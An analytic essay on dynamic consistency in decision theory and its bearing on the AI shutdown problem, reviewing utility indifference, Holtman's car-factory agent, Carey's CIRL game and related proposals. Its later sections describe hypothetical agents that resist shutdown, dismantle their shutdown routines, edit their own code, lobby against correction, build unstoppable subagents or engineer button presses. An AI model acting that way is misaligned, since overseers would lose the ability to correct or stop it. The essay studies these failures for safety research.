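Rhoda, the cautious agent who chose A over B and D over C among Allais's tickets, violates P2, so she must violate dynamic consistency or consequentialism. To see how, suppose she first learns whether the ticket's number is between 1 and 11. If it is, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven tickets and nothing on the other. If it isn't, she gets a fixed prize.

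To her, the gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 200, or about 165.3, and the certain million is worth 100. The table shows which plan she prefers before and after she learns that the ticket is in this range.

| Prize on tickets 12–100 | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | The certain million (100 against 99.01) | The gamble (165.3 against 100) |
| Nothing | The gamble (2 against 1.21) | The gamble (165.3 against 100) |

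Her preference reverses in the first row. Siniscalchi uses the same tree, and an agent with the same attitude to risk, to show that inconsistency doesn't require uncertainty about the probabilities.

Other people with Allais's preferences might take the certain million after learning that the ticket is between 1 and 11. They would be consistent in the first row but would reverse their preference in the second. If they ignore what the other tickets would have paid, they make the same choice in both rows after learning this. But beforehand they prefer different plans in the two rows, so one plan must conflict with the later choice.

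### Letting what didn't happen count

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) responds by rejecting consequentialism. Expected-utility maximizers have separable preferences, meaning that they evaluate each possibility independently of the others, and agents like Rhoda don't. If she ignored the other tickets once she had learned more, she would be adopting the separability that she rejects. In Machina's words, quoted by Gul and Lantto, a risk that someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed". It can still affect what she wants now, much as having eaten dinner affects whether you want another one.

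On this view, Rhoda can take the certain million in the first tree and the gamble in the second. She faces the same two options in both, but in the first tree she has also borne a risk in which the other tickets would have paid $1 million. She is then dynamically consistent but still violates P2. The proof fails at step 3, which assumes that the other tickets make no difference after she learns that they didn't come up.

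Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. After the coin has picked a child, she doesn't want to toss again, although she still has the same options. Her choice seems sensible. But a defender of consequentialism can say that "this child gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "this child gets the treat". Gul and Lantto suspect that such examples depend on fairness and on having only one treat to give, and so may be less informative about rational choice in general.

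Gul and Lantto accept that full consequentialism isn't compelling, and replace it with a weaker condition. If the lottery the agent favoured at the start is still available later, and every later option was also available at the start, then that lottery must still be acceptable. The agent has no reason to be disappointed, because it can still have what it wanted, or elated, because it has no new options.

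Gul and Lantto prove that the weaker condition is equivalent to betweenness for agents whose preferences are continuous and favour better chances of better prizes, and whose choices in trees match those preferences. An agent satisfies betweenness if, whenever it is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. Betweenness is compatible with many observed violations of expected utility, but not with Rhoda's preferences, since she can value two options equally and still dislike tossing a coin between them.

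Rejecting consequentialism also makes an agent harder to predict, because you need to know what it could have won earlier as well as the options it has now. Siniscalchi adds that the same information may seem to remove an agent's uncertainty about probabilities in one tree but not in another. *Dynamic consistency for non-expected utility preferences* avoids P2 more formally, by using one set of states to describe events and another to define acts. When the two sets differ enough, some agents are dynamically consistent and still violate the sure-thing principle.

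Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2019) raises a different objection, about which events belong in the partition. His example is an investor in a company that is testing a drug. She knows the drug has a one-third chance of regular performance, but not how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad. She prefers a bet that pays if performance is regular to one that pays if it is good. If both bets also pay when performance is bad, she prefers the one on good, because she knows "good or bad" has a probability of two-thirds. Her preferences violate P2 but fit maxmin expected utility, under which an agent has a set of probability functions and values an act at its lowest expected utility under any of them.

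The usual argument is that she will make the same choice in both cases after learning that performance isn't bad, so one of her earlier preferences must conflict with that choice. Hill replies that this assumes she expected to learn exactly whether performance is bad. If she thought the company might also announce nothing, she could prefer one bet after hearing "not bad" and the other after hearing nothing. Each of her earlier preferences would then agree with one of her later ones.

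Hill also proves that if she expected to learn exactly whether performance is bad, dynamic consistency would restrict her beliefs so much that she wouldn't have had these preferences in the first place. So his argument applies to agents who aren't sure what they will be told. An agent waiting to see whether someone presses a button may know that it will learn exactly that, and dynamic consistency then restricts which beliefs it can have.

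### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose later preferences will conflict with its plan can respond in several ways. Suppose tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, and Rhoda can either accept the draw or take a guaranteed prize with a utility of 99.5. If she accepts the draw, she learns whether the ticket is between 1 and 11, then chooses between the certain million and the gamble.

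| Type of agent | What she does | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts, intending to take the million, then takes the gamble | 99.01 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would gamble, and refuses the draw | 99.5 |
| Resolute | Accepts, and takes the million as planned | 100 |

A naive agent ignores the coming change in her preferences. She turns down the guaranteed prize and ends up with a result that she ranked below it at the time.

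In sophisticated choice, which Strotz called consistent planning, the agent chooses the best plan "among those that [s]he will actually follow". Many economists describe this as a game between a person's earlier and later selves, but Siniscalchi shows how to define it for a single agent, using only her initial preferences between decision trees. A sophisticated Rhoda who has to accept the draw would pay almost 1 to have the gamble removed, because this would raise the value of the draw from 99.01 to 100. She places no value on having both options later, which shows that she expects to choose the gamble.

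An agent can lose much more through sophistication than Rhoda does. In another of Siniscalchi's examples, an agent bets on A or B and wins 1 if it is right. Before betting, it can see a signal that points to one of them. The agent uses maxmin expected utility and considers two probability functions, along with mixtures of them. Both functions give probability 0.1 to each of the two ways the signal can be wrong. One function gives the remaining 0.8 to "the signal points to A and A is right", and the other gives it to "the signal points to B and B is right". The signal is therefore right with probability 0.8 under either function.

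Before seeing the signal, the agent values following it at 0.8. But if the signal points to A, the second function implies that A is wrong, because it gives zero probability to a correct signal pointing to A. In the worst case, betting on A is now worth 0 and betting on B is worth 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the agent bets on B. If the signal points to B, the agent bets on A. It therefore always bets against a signal that it considers 80% reliable.

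A sophisticated agent foresees this. It values betting against the signal at 0.2 and betting without a signal at 0.1, so the information is worth only 0.1 to it. If it could commit to following the signal, the information would be worth 0.7. In other cases the commitment problem is so severe that a sophisticated agent would pay to avoid information. Hill objects to calling the refused information free because, on his account, agents refuse it only when accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive.

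An agent may also be indifferent between two options after learning, even though it preferred one beforehand. A consistent planner then follows the earlier preference. Siniscalchi considers a stricter rule, under which later indifference implies earlier indifference. He proves that, under mild assumptions, this rule brings back both P2 and dynamic consistency.

A resolute agent gets the best result by the standards it had at the start, but it has to carry out the plan even when it no longer wants to. Rhoda, for example, must take something worth 100 to her when she could have something worth 165.3. A resolute agent also sticks to bad plans. If it started with a mistaken version of UN and its plan didn't provide for correction, it would carry on despite the correction.

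### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Even an expected-utility maximizer that conditionalizes can want to abandon its plan. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just costs you $100. According to LessWrong's article, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing then, although both would have recommended agreeing to pay beforehand.

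This doesn't contradict the proof that expected-utility maximizers satisfy the two formal conditions. Paying is better given heads and worse given tails, so neither condition applies. The argument that the best plan stays the best doesn't apply either, because it assumed that the agent could change what it does after one event without affecting what it gets if another happens instead. Here, an agent that would refuse after tails gets nothing if the coin lands heads.

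Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict by evaluating whole policies, which specify what to do after every possible observation. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its initial probabilities and follows it whatever it observes, so it pays Omega. A resolute agent would also pay, but against its later preference, whereas an updateless agent has no such preference to overcome because it still evaluates its choice using its initial probabilities. In ordinary problems, where actions after one observation don't affect the results after another, an updateless agent behaves just like one that conditionalizes.

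One drawback is that the agent may give up $100 when it knows it will get nothing back. Its behavior also depends heavily on its starting point. If it started by maximizing UN, it will keep choosing the policy that was best for UN and treat a correction only as evidence about how to maximize UN. This is a serious problem if the correction is needed because UN contains a mistake.

### Whether exploitability shows irrationality

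*On The Independence Axiom* summarizes, then questions, the usual argument that anyone who violates the axioms of expected utility can become a money pump, accepting a series of trades that each look good but together leave them worse off. Suppose Rhoda holds option B from the Allais problem. She pays 0.5 to exchange it for A, since a guaranteed 99.5 is better than 99.01. If she then learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, she pays another 0.5 to switch back to B. Whatever the ticket, she gets the prize B would have given her, minus what she paid.

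The pump works only if Rhoda is naive. A sophisticated Rhoda foresees the second trade and refuses the first, and a resolute Rhoda makes the first trade and refuses the second. So the pump gives her a reason not to be naive, but doesn't show that her preferences are irrational.

The guaranteed prize is a stronger objection because nobody has to exploit Rhoda. A sophisticated Rhoda ends up with 99.5, although accepting the draw and taking the million would have given her 100 on every ticket. Whether this makes her irrational depends on whether that plan was available to her, which Briggs and Buchak dispute. A designer can avoid the loss by choosing preferences that don't cause it, or by giving the agent a way to commit itself.

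An agent's exploitability also doesn't determine which of its two conflicting preferences should change. The agent discussed earlier maximizes UN until its programmers replace UN with US after a press. If it is naive, a stranger could sell it a lock that prevents shutdown, then charge it again after the press to remove the lock. Yet the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after the press. Its programmers could remove the conflict by giving it, from the start, a single utility function that covers both cases, but they would then face the earlier problem of setting the payoff for shutting down.

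## Compensating an agent for shutdown: indifference before and after it learns

A fixed payoff for shutdown soon goes out of date as the agent learns. Utility indifference is a family of designs in which the agent calculates the payoff itself. If someone presses the shutdown button, a compensation term raises or lowers the agent's utility so that it expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. In simple models, this removes the agent's incentive to cause or prevent a press. It also tends to remove any incentive to preserve its ability to shut down properly.

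### Armstrong's proposal

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. (Arbital's later article has the same title.) An AI that minded being destroyed would first neutralize the detonator or the person holding it, but one that didn't mind would have no reason to add this step to its plans, so people could still destroy it.

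Armstrong wanted a method that works even if nobody fully understands the AI's utility function. If the designers knew exactly how much utility the AI assigned to turning against people, they could assign the same utility to the AI's destruction, but they would do better to make turning against people worthless to it.

The method starts with an event X, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives. Armstrong groups the possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Within each group, let U₁ be the expected utility given that X happens, and U₀ the expected utility given that it doesn't. Armstrong adds U₀ − U₁ to the utility of each world in the group if X happens in that world, and otherwise leaves the world's utility unchanged.

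Suppose the AI expects a utility of 10 if there is no explosion. If there is one, its utility will be 0 or 4 with equal probability, so U₁ is 2 and the term is 8. Adding the term gives the two explosion worlds utilities of 8 and 12, which average 10. The AI still prefers the better explosion by the same amount, but it no longer cares whether there is an explosion.

Armstrong proves that an agent with the new utility function makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X. Since this includes probabilities close to zero, the agent plans as if X almost certainly won't happen. That is fine if X destroys the agent, but less so if the agent still has work to do after X, such as putting down heavy machinery safely.

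Armstrong prefers a quantum event partly because its probability stays constant. If the agent became certain that X would happen, it would also have to divide zero by zero to calculate its expected utility given not-X.

Arbital adapts the proposal to an agent with two utility functions. The agent gets UN if there is no press, and US plus a compensation term if there is one, where

compensation term = best attainable expected UN − best attainable expected US.

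If the agent does as well as it can under US after a press, the US terms cancel and its total payoff equals what it could have expected under UN. Armstrong's own compensation term uses conditional expectations instead of best attainable values, which causes separate problems when the agent can influence the event.

### Recalculating the term after learning

Suppose the agent's job is equally likely to be worth 15 or 5 under UN, and shutting down is worth 6 under US. The job's expected value is 10, so the compensation term is 10 − 6 = 4, and the agent expects 10 whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. The agent then learns how the job will go.

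| What the agent learns | Carrying on | Shutting down, if the term stays at 4 | Shutting down, with a new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job will go well | 15 | 10 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| The job will go badly | 5 | 10 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

If the term stays at 4, the agent wants to prevent a press after good news and cause one after bad news. Recalculating the term removes both incentives.

This is a problem because the agent can foresee it. Before it learns anything, the agent evaluates every future using a compensation term of 4. Suppose it will be able to control the button without losing any value once it has learned how the job will go. The plan "press only if the job will go badly" then gives it 15 after good news and 10 after bad news, an average of 12.5. But if its later self recalculates the term, it will have no reason to carry out the plan. Leaving the button alone is worth only 10 to the earlier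 agent, assuming that a press is equally likely after good and bad news. The earlier agent would therefore give up as much as 2.5 to stop its later self from recalculating, perhaps by editing its own code.

The amount the agent would pay depends on how much it expects to learn. If the job could turn out to be worth 20 or 0, the plan would be worth 15 and the agent would pay up to 5. If it expected to learn nothing, it would pay nothing.

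Arbital calls this agent dynamically inconsistent because it doesn't approve of future versions of itself that use a different term. The agent also fails the formal definition of dynamic consistency. Before it learns anything, it strictly prefers the plan to doing nothing. But whatever it learns, it will be indifferent between pressing the button and leaving it alone, and therefore between the plan and doing nothing.

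The agent may not even need to edit its code. If it breaks later ties in favour of its earlier preference, as a consistent planner does, it will press the button after bad news because it once wanted to. A small penalty for pressing the button would prevent this. A naive agent wouldn't give anything up to stop the recalculation because it wouldn't foresee it, but relying on a capable agent to stay naive would be unwise. A resolute agent would carry out the plan.

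### Building the recalculation into the utility function

Alternatively, the designers can write the recalculation rule into the agent's utility function from the start. The agent then evaluates each possible future using the term it would have in that future. A press is worth 15 after good news and 5 after bad news, so "press only if the job will go badly" is worth 10, the same as leaving the button alone. The utility function never changes, and the agent has no reason to interfere with its later self.

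Arbital reports an objection to this by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The compensation term subtracts the best attainable US, so anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the term by the same amount.

Suppose the agent expects 10 under UN and could get 6 under US by shutting down. It can dismantle its shutdown routine and use the parts for its job. This would raise the value of the job to 10.5, but after a press it could then get at most 1 under US.

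| | Keep the routine | Dismantle it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without a press | 10 | 10.5 |
| Best attainable US after a press | 6 | 1 |
| Compensation term | 4 | 9.5 |
| Utility with a press | 10 | 10.5 |

The agent dismantles the routine. It would do so even if it were certain that someone was about to press the button, because the higher term makes up for the whole loss under US. If the term had stayed at 4, a press would have been worth only 5 without the routine, and the agent would have kept the routine if the chance of a press was more than one in eleven.

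So the agent behaves as if UN were its entire utility function. Arbital's lesson is to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Dynamic consistency doesn't help here, because the agent is already consistent. It plans from the start to remove its ability to shut down, and it sticks to that plan.

The designers therefore face a dilemma. An agent that recalculates the term without having planned to will want to prevent the recalculation, but if the recalculation is built in, the agent won't look after anything that matters only under US.

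### Bob walks through London

The same problem came up in a public exchange in 2025. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces some of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers did much of the early work on shutdown. In that material, MIRI considers scaling the two utility functions so that the agent expects equal utility from each. MIRI writes that this "can work for a single moment, but not much longer", because the agent's options change. After a setback, for example, it will want to press the shutdown button, like the agent that learns its job will go badly.

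A commenter replied with a story set in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for each minute left before midnight when he gets there. Alice has a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The device calculates how long each journey would take from where he is and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

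Suppose there are 100 minutes until midnight. If no one presses the button, Bob expects £80. If someone does, he expects £70 for reaching the cathedral plus the £10 adjustment, which is also £80. Now suppose traffic puts the bridge 35 minutes away. He expects £65 if he carries on. If someone presses the button, he expects £70 for the cathedral minus a £5 adjustment, which is also £65, so he still has nothing to gain from a press.

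But Bob doesn't prepare for Alice to press the button either. The commenter points out that he wouldn't give up even a second to take a route that passes close to both the bridge and the cathedral. Suppose such a route would make his walk to the bridge one minute longer but leave him 5 minutes from the cathedral instead of 30. If Alice then pressed the button, he would reach the cathedral 25 minutes sooner. But he would get £79 instead of £80, because his pay after a press depends only on how quickly he could have reached the bridge. So he takes the fastest route to the bridge even if he knows that Alice is about to press the button.

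The commenter notes that the designers could write Bob's compensation for every time and place into his utility function in advance, so nobody has to calculate it when someone presses the button. This makes the design a version of the built-in term, and Bob's refusal to prepare is a milder form of the agent dismantling its shutdown routine.

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) separates several aims that this story combines. A designer may want an agent's rewards to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. Or the designer may want the agent to behave as if the event could never happen, which the paper calls effective disbelief. Another aim is a seamless transition from one reward function to another, with the agent acting as if it hadn't anticipated the change. Bob is unprepared for the change because he makes a seamless transition.

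MIRI anticipates cleverer schemes than a fixed balance. It compares one to an agent that believes nobody can ever press the button, and argues that such an agent would frighten its user after each setback, so that presses coincide with setbacks. The commenter says a known adjustment to the method avoids this, but that depends on how the agent treats its own influence over the button.

By February 2026, nobody in the thread had directly answered the story about Bob. Much of the discussion was about whether expected utility theory is a good model of capable agents. The reply seems to defeat the argument about setbacks, which applies to a balance that is set once and never adjusted. But the commenter claimed to have solved only the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions without giving the agent an incentive to control the switch. MIRI also wanted an agent that would preserve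 the code for switching and build the same button into any other agents it made. Bob has no evident reason to do either. He would leave his radio receiver behind if it slowed him down and his pay also made up for the effects of losing it.

### Compensated relative to what?

Compensation has to match something the agent would otherwise have had. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that the choice of what to match matters a lot. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a formal model in which an AI system learns what a person values from what the person does. Carey asks what happens if the system's code contains a mistake.

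In Carey's game, the system chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. One system in ten has a sign error and counts the −50 as a gain of 54. So in 5% of cases, the system has the error and the risky action is worth −50, and the system takes it whatever the person says. These cases lower the person's average payoff by 2.5, more than the maximum of 1.9 they could gain from all the other cases.

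Carey then adds a point before the disaster at which the person can order a shutdown, and hard-codes the system to obey. The person can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the system does something else. A working system produces 1 and a faulty one produces 0, so the person gets 0.9 on average.

The difficulty returns if the system can take a detour around that point. Suppose it gets as much for shutting down as it would expect to get by carrying on from the point where the order can reach it. If the detour would leave it slightly worse off, it takes the normal route and obeys the order, and the person gets 0.9 again. But if it would gain even slightly from the detour, it takes it, and the faulty system causes the disaster. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the system might find another use for the materials or computing power that the button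 takes up.

The same reasoning applies to dismantling the shutdown routine. An agent gets 10 if it keeps the routine, with or without a press, and 10.5 if it removes the routine beforehand. Carey also describes the detour as the system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, and concludes that this kind of compensation gives the system no reason to preserve its shutdown properties in any subagents it builds.

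The designer could instead match the compensation to what the system would get by avoiding shutdown altogether, detour included. That leaves the system exactly indifferent, so its behavior is often undefined. The designer could tell it to break ties by deferring to the person, but Carey points out that it would then have to defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in making it autonomous.

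### A car factory that can be corrected

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first released in 2019) develops a compensated agent in more detail and tests it in simulations. The agent runs a car factory. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars, with a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, with a reward of 1 each. After six steps, people in the simulation decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

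Without compensation, the agent lobbies for a later press. In one simulation, Holtman stopped this by raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

Holtman's agent instead calculates a single correction at the moment of the press. The correction is what a UN-maximizer could have earned from then on, minus what a US-maximizer can earn. If ten steps remain and we ignore discounting, building petrol cars would have earned 200 and building electric cars will earn 100, so the correction is 100. In the simulations, this agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, however effective its lobbying would have been. Holtman also proves that, under some conditions on the world, the agent acts exactly like a UN-maximizer before the press and a US-maximizer afterwards.

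#### Why it keeps its aims but not its equipment

Soares and colleagues concluded that designs like this don't give the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes part of that conclusion to their model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. In Holtman's model the reward function is a physical part of the world, so the agent can rewrite it and other things can damage it.

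The correction helps somewhat here. It subtracts what a US-maximizer could get in the agent's situation, even if the agent no longer maximizes US. Suppose the agent with the shutdown routine could gain the same 0.5 under UN either by deleting its commitment to US or by dismantling its equipment. Either choice leaves it with 1 under US after a press.

| What the agent removes | What a US-maximizer could get | Term | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
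|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Its commitment to US | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Its shutdown equipment | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

If the agent deletes the commitment, it bears the loss, because a US-maximizer could still have used the equipment to get 6. It keeps the commitment as long as the chance of a press is above 10%. If it dismantles the equipment, the compensation term covers the loss, because even a US-maximizer could then get only 1. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the goal it will have after a press, but no reason to protect the means of achieving that goal.

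A large enough bribe can outweigh the agent's reason to protect its aims. In another simulation, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and after deleting the correction it starts lobbying. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty might spend much of its resources guarding against unlikely accidents, such as meteorite strikes. Anyone could also extort a couple of cars from it by threatening to change its reward function, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

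The agent neglects its equipment, as the example suggests. In one run, a physical process would disable electric-car production at step 10. The agent could have stopped it at step 3 by giving up one car, but didn't. It switched to electric cars after the button press, built them for three steps, and then built nothing. In another run, it upgraded its petrol line at step 6, immediately before the button press, and never used the upgrade.

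#### Adding a minimum standard for shutdown

Holtman fixes this by adding a separate penalty of 10,000 for any step in which the best attainable US is below a threshold (5 in the simulations). The agent then gives up the car at step 3 and keeps its ability to build electric cars. The penalty doesn't depend on when anyone presses the button, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to lobby.

A threshold of 5 would also stop the other agent from dismantling its routine, since that would lower the best attainable US from 6 to 1, but it would still allow a fall from 6 to 5. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how well a shutdown must go, although the compensation term was meant to make setting such numbers unnecessary.

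They also have to write a US that covers everything they want stopped. Suppose the agent builds a second assembly line under a subagent that ignores stop signals. Holtman's penalty deters this if the line builds complete petrol cars, because US gives those a negative reward. If the subagent builds only petrol engines, US doesn't count them, and the agent has no reason to make the line stoppable. Holtman plausibly suggests, but doesn't prove, that capable agents will usually want control over their subagents anyway, since they may need to change what those subagents are doing.

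Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the correction, so that it would care a little about what happened after the press. This agent avoided building an unstoppable assembly line for petrol cars, but it lobbied for a later press. In the example with the shutdown routine, 90% compensation wouldn't be enough to make the agent keep the routine. With an even chance of a press, keeping it would be worth 9.8 and dismantling it about 10.03. The designer would have to reduce the compensation further, which would give the agent more reason to prevent a press.

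#### What the proof assumes

If UN already includes an incentive to touch the button, compensation can't cancel it. Holtman gave the agent a chance to press or disable the button during one step, and varied how many cars it could build while doing so. The agent left the button alone if production fell by 1%, was indifferent if production was unaffected, and pressed or disabled the button if production rose by 1%. Carey found the same sensitivity to small gains.

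Holtman proposes making interference difficult. For example, people could regularly send the agent a message, signed with a secret key, permitting it to keep using UN, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or break into the centre that sends the messages. This may work against an agent with limited options, but the design's safety would then depend partly on ordinary security.

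The proof also requires the agent to have some best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. No design can guarantee this in every world. In Holtman's example, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring. Another condition is that the rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent has, although Holtman gives a more complicated correction that doesn't need this condition.

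Hudson objects that Holtman's approach has trouble when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. This criticism seems too strong for the factory design, which puts the reward function inside the world. But the simpler proof still requires that nothing else in the world depend on what that function is.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own method, a recent one, is related to compensation. It lets the agent freely accept or refuse any request to change its goal or shut it down. For each action, the agent predicts how much reward it would get under its original goal if it refused all such requests. It then receives that predicted reward whether or not it accepts them, plus a small bonus if it does.

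Take Hudson's grid, where the agent can walk straight to a target or first disable the shutdown requests. Suppose that under the original goal, walking straight there is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and that disabling them first is worth 9 either way. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards become:

| Route | Refuse requests | Accept requests |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the target | 10 | 10.1 |
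| Disable requests first | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request on the way. It could have refused a request without losing anything, so it had no reason to give anything up to disable the requests.

The agent is also myopic, meaning it maximizes only its immediate reward. It can still pursue long-term goals because the prediction takes the future into account. But it doesn't care what reward its later self will receive, so it has no reason to give up reward to stop that self from recalculating. Myopia therefore avoids the conflict that Arbital describes between earlier and later versions of the agent.

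Hudson proves that the method makes a goal corrigible without reducing performance, provided that the original goal doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal. In this proof, a corrigible agent has no incentive to avoid updates, but it need not prepare for them. The method calculates each reward as if the agent will refuse the update, so, like Bob, the agent gives no weight to what it will need afterward. Hudson also warns that disabling the requests must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no strict reason not to disable them. An extension of the method covers any new agents that the agent creates.

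### Preferences about how things happen

Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, suspects that people have been looking for the wrong kind of utility function. Someone who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, and ends up with the pizza they started with, has wasted their money if they care only about which pizza they get, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. In that case, their preferences are also about what happens along the way.

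Byrnes thinks corrigibility requires preferences like these. An AI could take over now and hand back power much later if it wanted humans to *end up* in control, but not if it wanted them to *remain* in control. Byrnes sketches an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control, then combines the two scores. A plan to delete the off-switch, or to build a successor without one, would score badly on control, which would give the AI a reason to reject it.

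One commenter pointed out that earlier researchers hadn't restricted themselves to final outcomes. In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, utility depends on the whole history: the first action, the observation and the second action. The built-in compensation term also depends on history, because it takes into account the agent's situation when the button is pressed. So letting the agent care about history doesn't solve the problem by itself. Another critic asked Byrnes to define "humans remain in control" mathematically in a small example, so that people could look for flaws. Byrnes accepts that it is an open question how an AI would learn such a concept and apply it in unfamiliar situations.

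History-dependent preferences let a designer reject an assumption behind one of Thornley's theorems. As Thorstad states it, the assumption is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did when it could influence the shutdown button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem reject it.

Suppose the agent whose term is fixed at 4 has learned that its job will go well. A press would now leave it 5 worse off, so lowering the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 raises its expected utility by 2. If its utility function subtracts 3 from any history in which it tampers with the button, it won't tamper. It is also dynamically consistent, because it maximizes the same function of the whole history before and after learning. But if a press would leave it 50 worse off, the same tampering would gain it 20, and a penalty of 3 would be far too small. The designer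 again has to guess a number in advance, and must also define tampering well enough that the agent can't find a way around the definition.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids having to choose the size of a penalty by defining several utility functions over histories and ranking them in strict order, with the ordinary task last. One measure it considers is whether the shutdown button works. The agent considers the task only when choosing between policies that do equally well on everything ranked above it. If a working shutdown routine ranks above the task, the agent will not dismantle it for any gain on the task, whether 0.5 or 5,000.

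Strict priority could make the agent as preoccupied with remote dangers as Holtman's agent was under the very large penalty. If it scored higher each time it made the button slightly more reliable, it might never do its task. The optimal policy in *Core Safety Values* instead leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. To follow that policy, the agent has to predict how its own actions affect that chance.

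## When the agent's own acts change the chance of shutdown

Compensation can make an agent indifferent to the probability that someone will press its shutdown button. The agent may still care which outcomes coincide with a press, and it can often influence which ones do. The compensated utility function that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015 has this problem.

### The 2015 utility function

Let a be the agent's first action. The function is

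U = UN if there is no press,

U = US + f(a) if there is a press,

and the compensation term is

f(a) = E[UN | no press; a] − E[US | press; a].

The first part of f gives the agent what it would expect without a press, and the second takes away what it expects to get under US. Both are conditional expectations given the first action, whereas Arbital's version of Armstrong's term uses the best attainable values. (Pseudocode by Carey and Everitt adds the term to UN instead of US after a press. This looks like a misprint, since the two cases would no longer balance.)

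The designer can calculate f even though it depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. When the agent chooses its second action, f is already fixed, so it can't affect which action is best. After a press the agent therefore maximizes US, and the designer can use that behavior to calculate f. If the agent acts and observes many times, f needs a separate correction for every partial history.

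To find out what the agent maximizes beforehand, add up the two cases:

E[U; a] = p(press; a) × (E[US | press; a] + f(a)) + p(no press; a) × E[UN | no press; a].

The US terms cancel inside the brackets, leaving E[UN | no press; a]. Both cases are now worth the same amount, and their probabilities sum to one, so

E[U; a] = E[UN | no press; a].

The probability of a press no longer affects how the agent values its acts. In the earlier example, without a press, the default act was worth 10 and the manipulative act 9. The agent now assigns them exactly those values, however much the manipulative act changes the chance of a press. Before it observes the button, the agent acts like a UN-maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button, even though its beliefs about this can be accurate.

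The term E[US | press; a] has also dropped out, so the agent neglects its shutdown equipment. Soares and colleagues see a conflict between two of their desiderata, since an agent that maximizes UN until a press has no reason to devote any resources to obedient subagents. They leave open how much it should devote to them.

### Betting that nobody will press the button

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023), a LessWrong post, describes a bet that this agent would accept. Suppose UN is the number of paperclips that exist a year from now. The agent can place a bet, in a sealed container, on whether it will be shut down. A researcher opens the container after 364 days, then makes one paperclip if nobody pressed the button or destroys a million if somebody did. Because the container stays sealed until then, the bet doesn't affect whether anyone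 presses the button.

The agent accepts the bet even if it is 99% sure that somebody will press the button. The bet lowers the expected number of paperclips by almost 990,000, but it raises the number by one if nobody presses the button, and the agent considers only that case.

Ordinary decisions can have the same structure. Suppose the agent can start either a project that is worth 11 if it finishes but −1,000 if it has to stop halfway, or a flexible project that is worth 10 either way. It starts the first project, however likely a button press is. The loss measured by UN can still matter even if people press the button because UN contains a mistake. A mistake in one part of UN doesn't make the rest worthless, and someone still has to deal with the half-finished project.

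### Managing the news

The agent can also gain by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. In an example from Soares and colleagues, UN is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can either watch the toss or first build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else will press it.

| Act | After heads | After tails | Expected UN given no press |
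|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | UN is 10, no press | UN is 0, no press | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Build the arm | UN is 10, no press | The arm presses the button | 1 × 10 = 10 |

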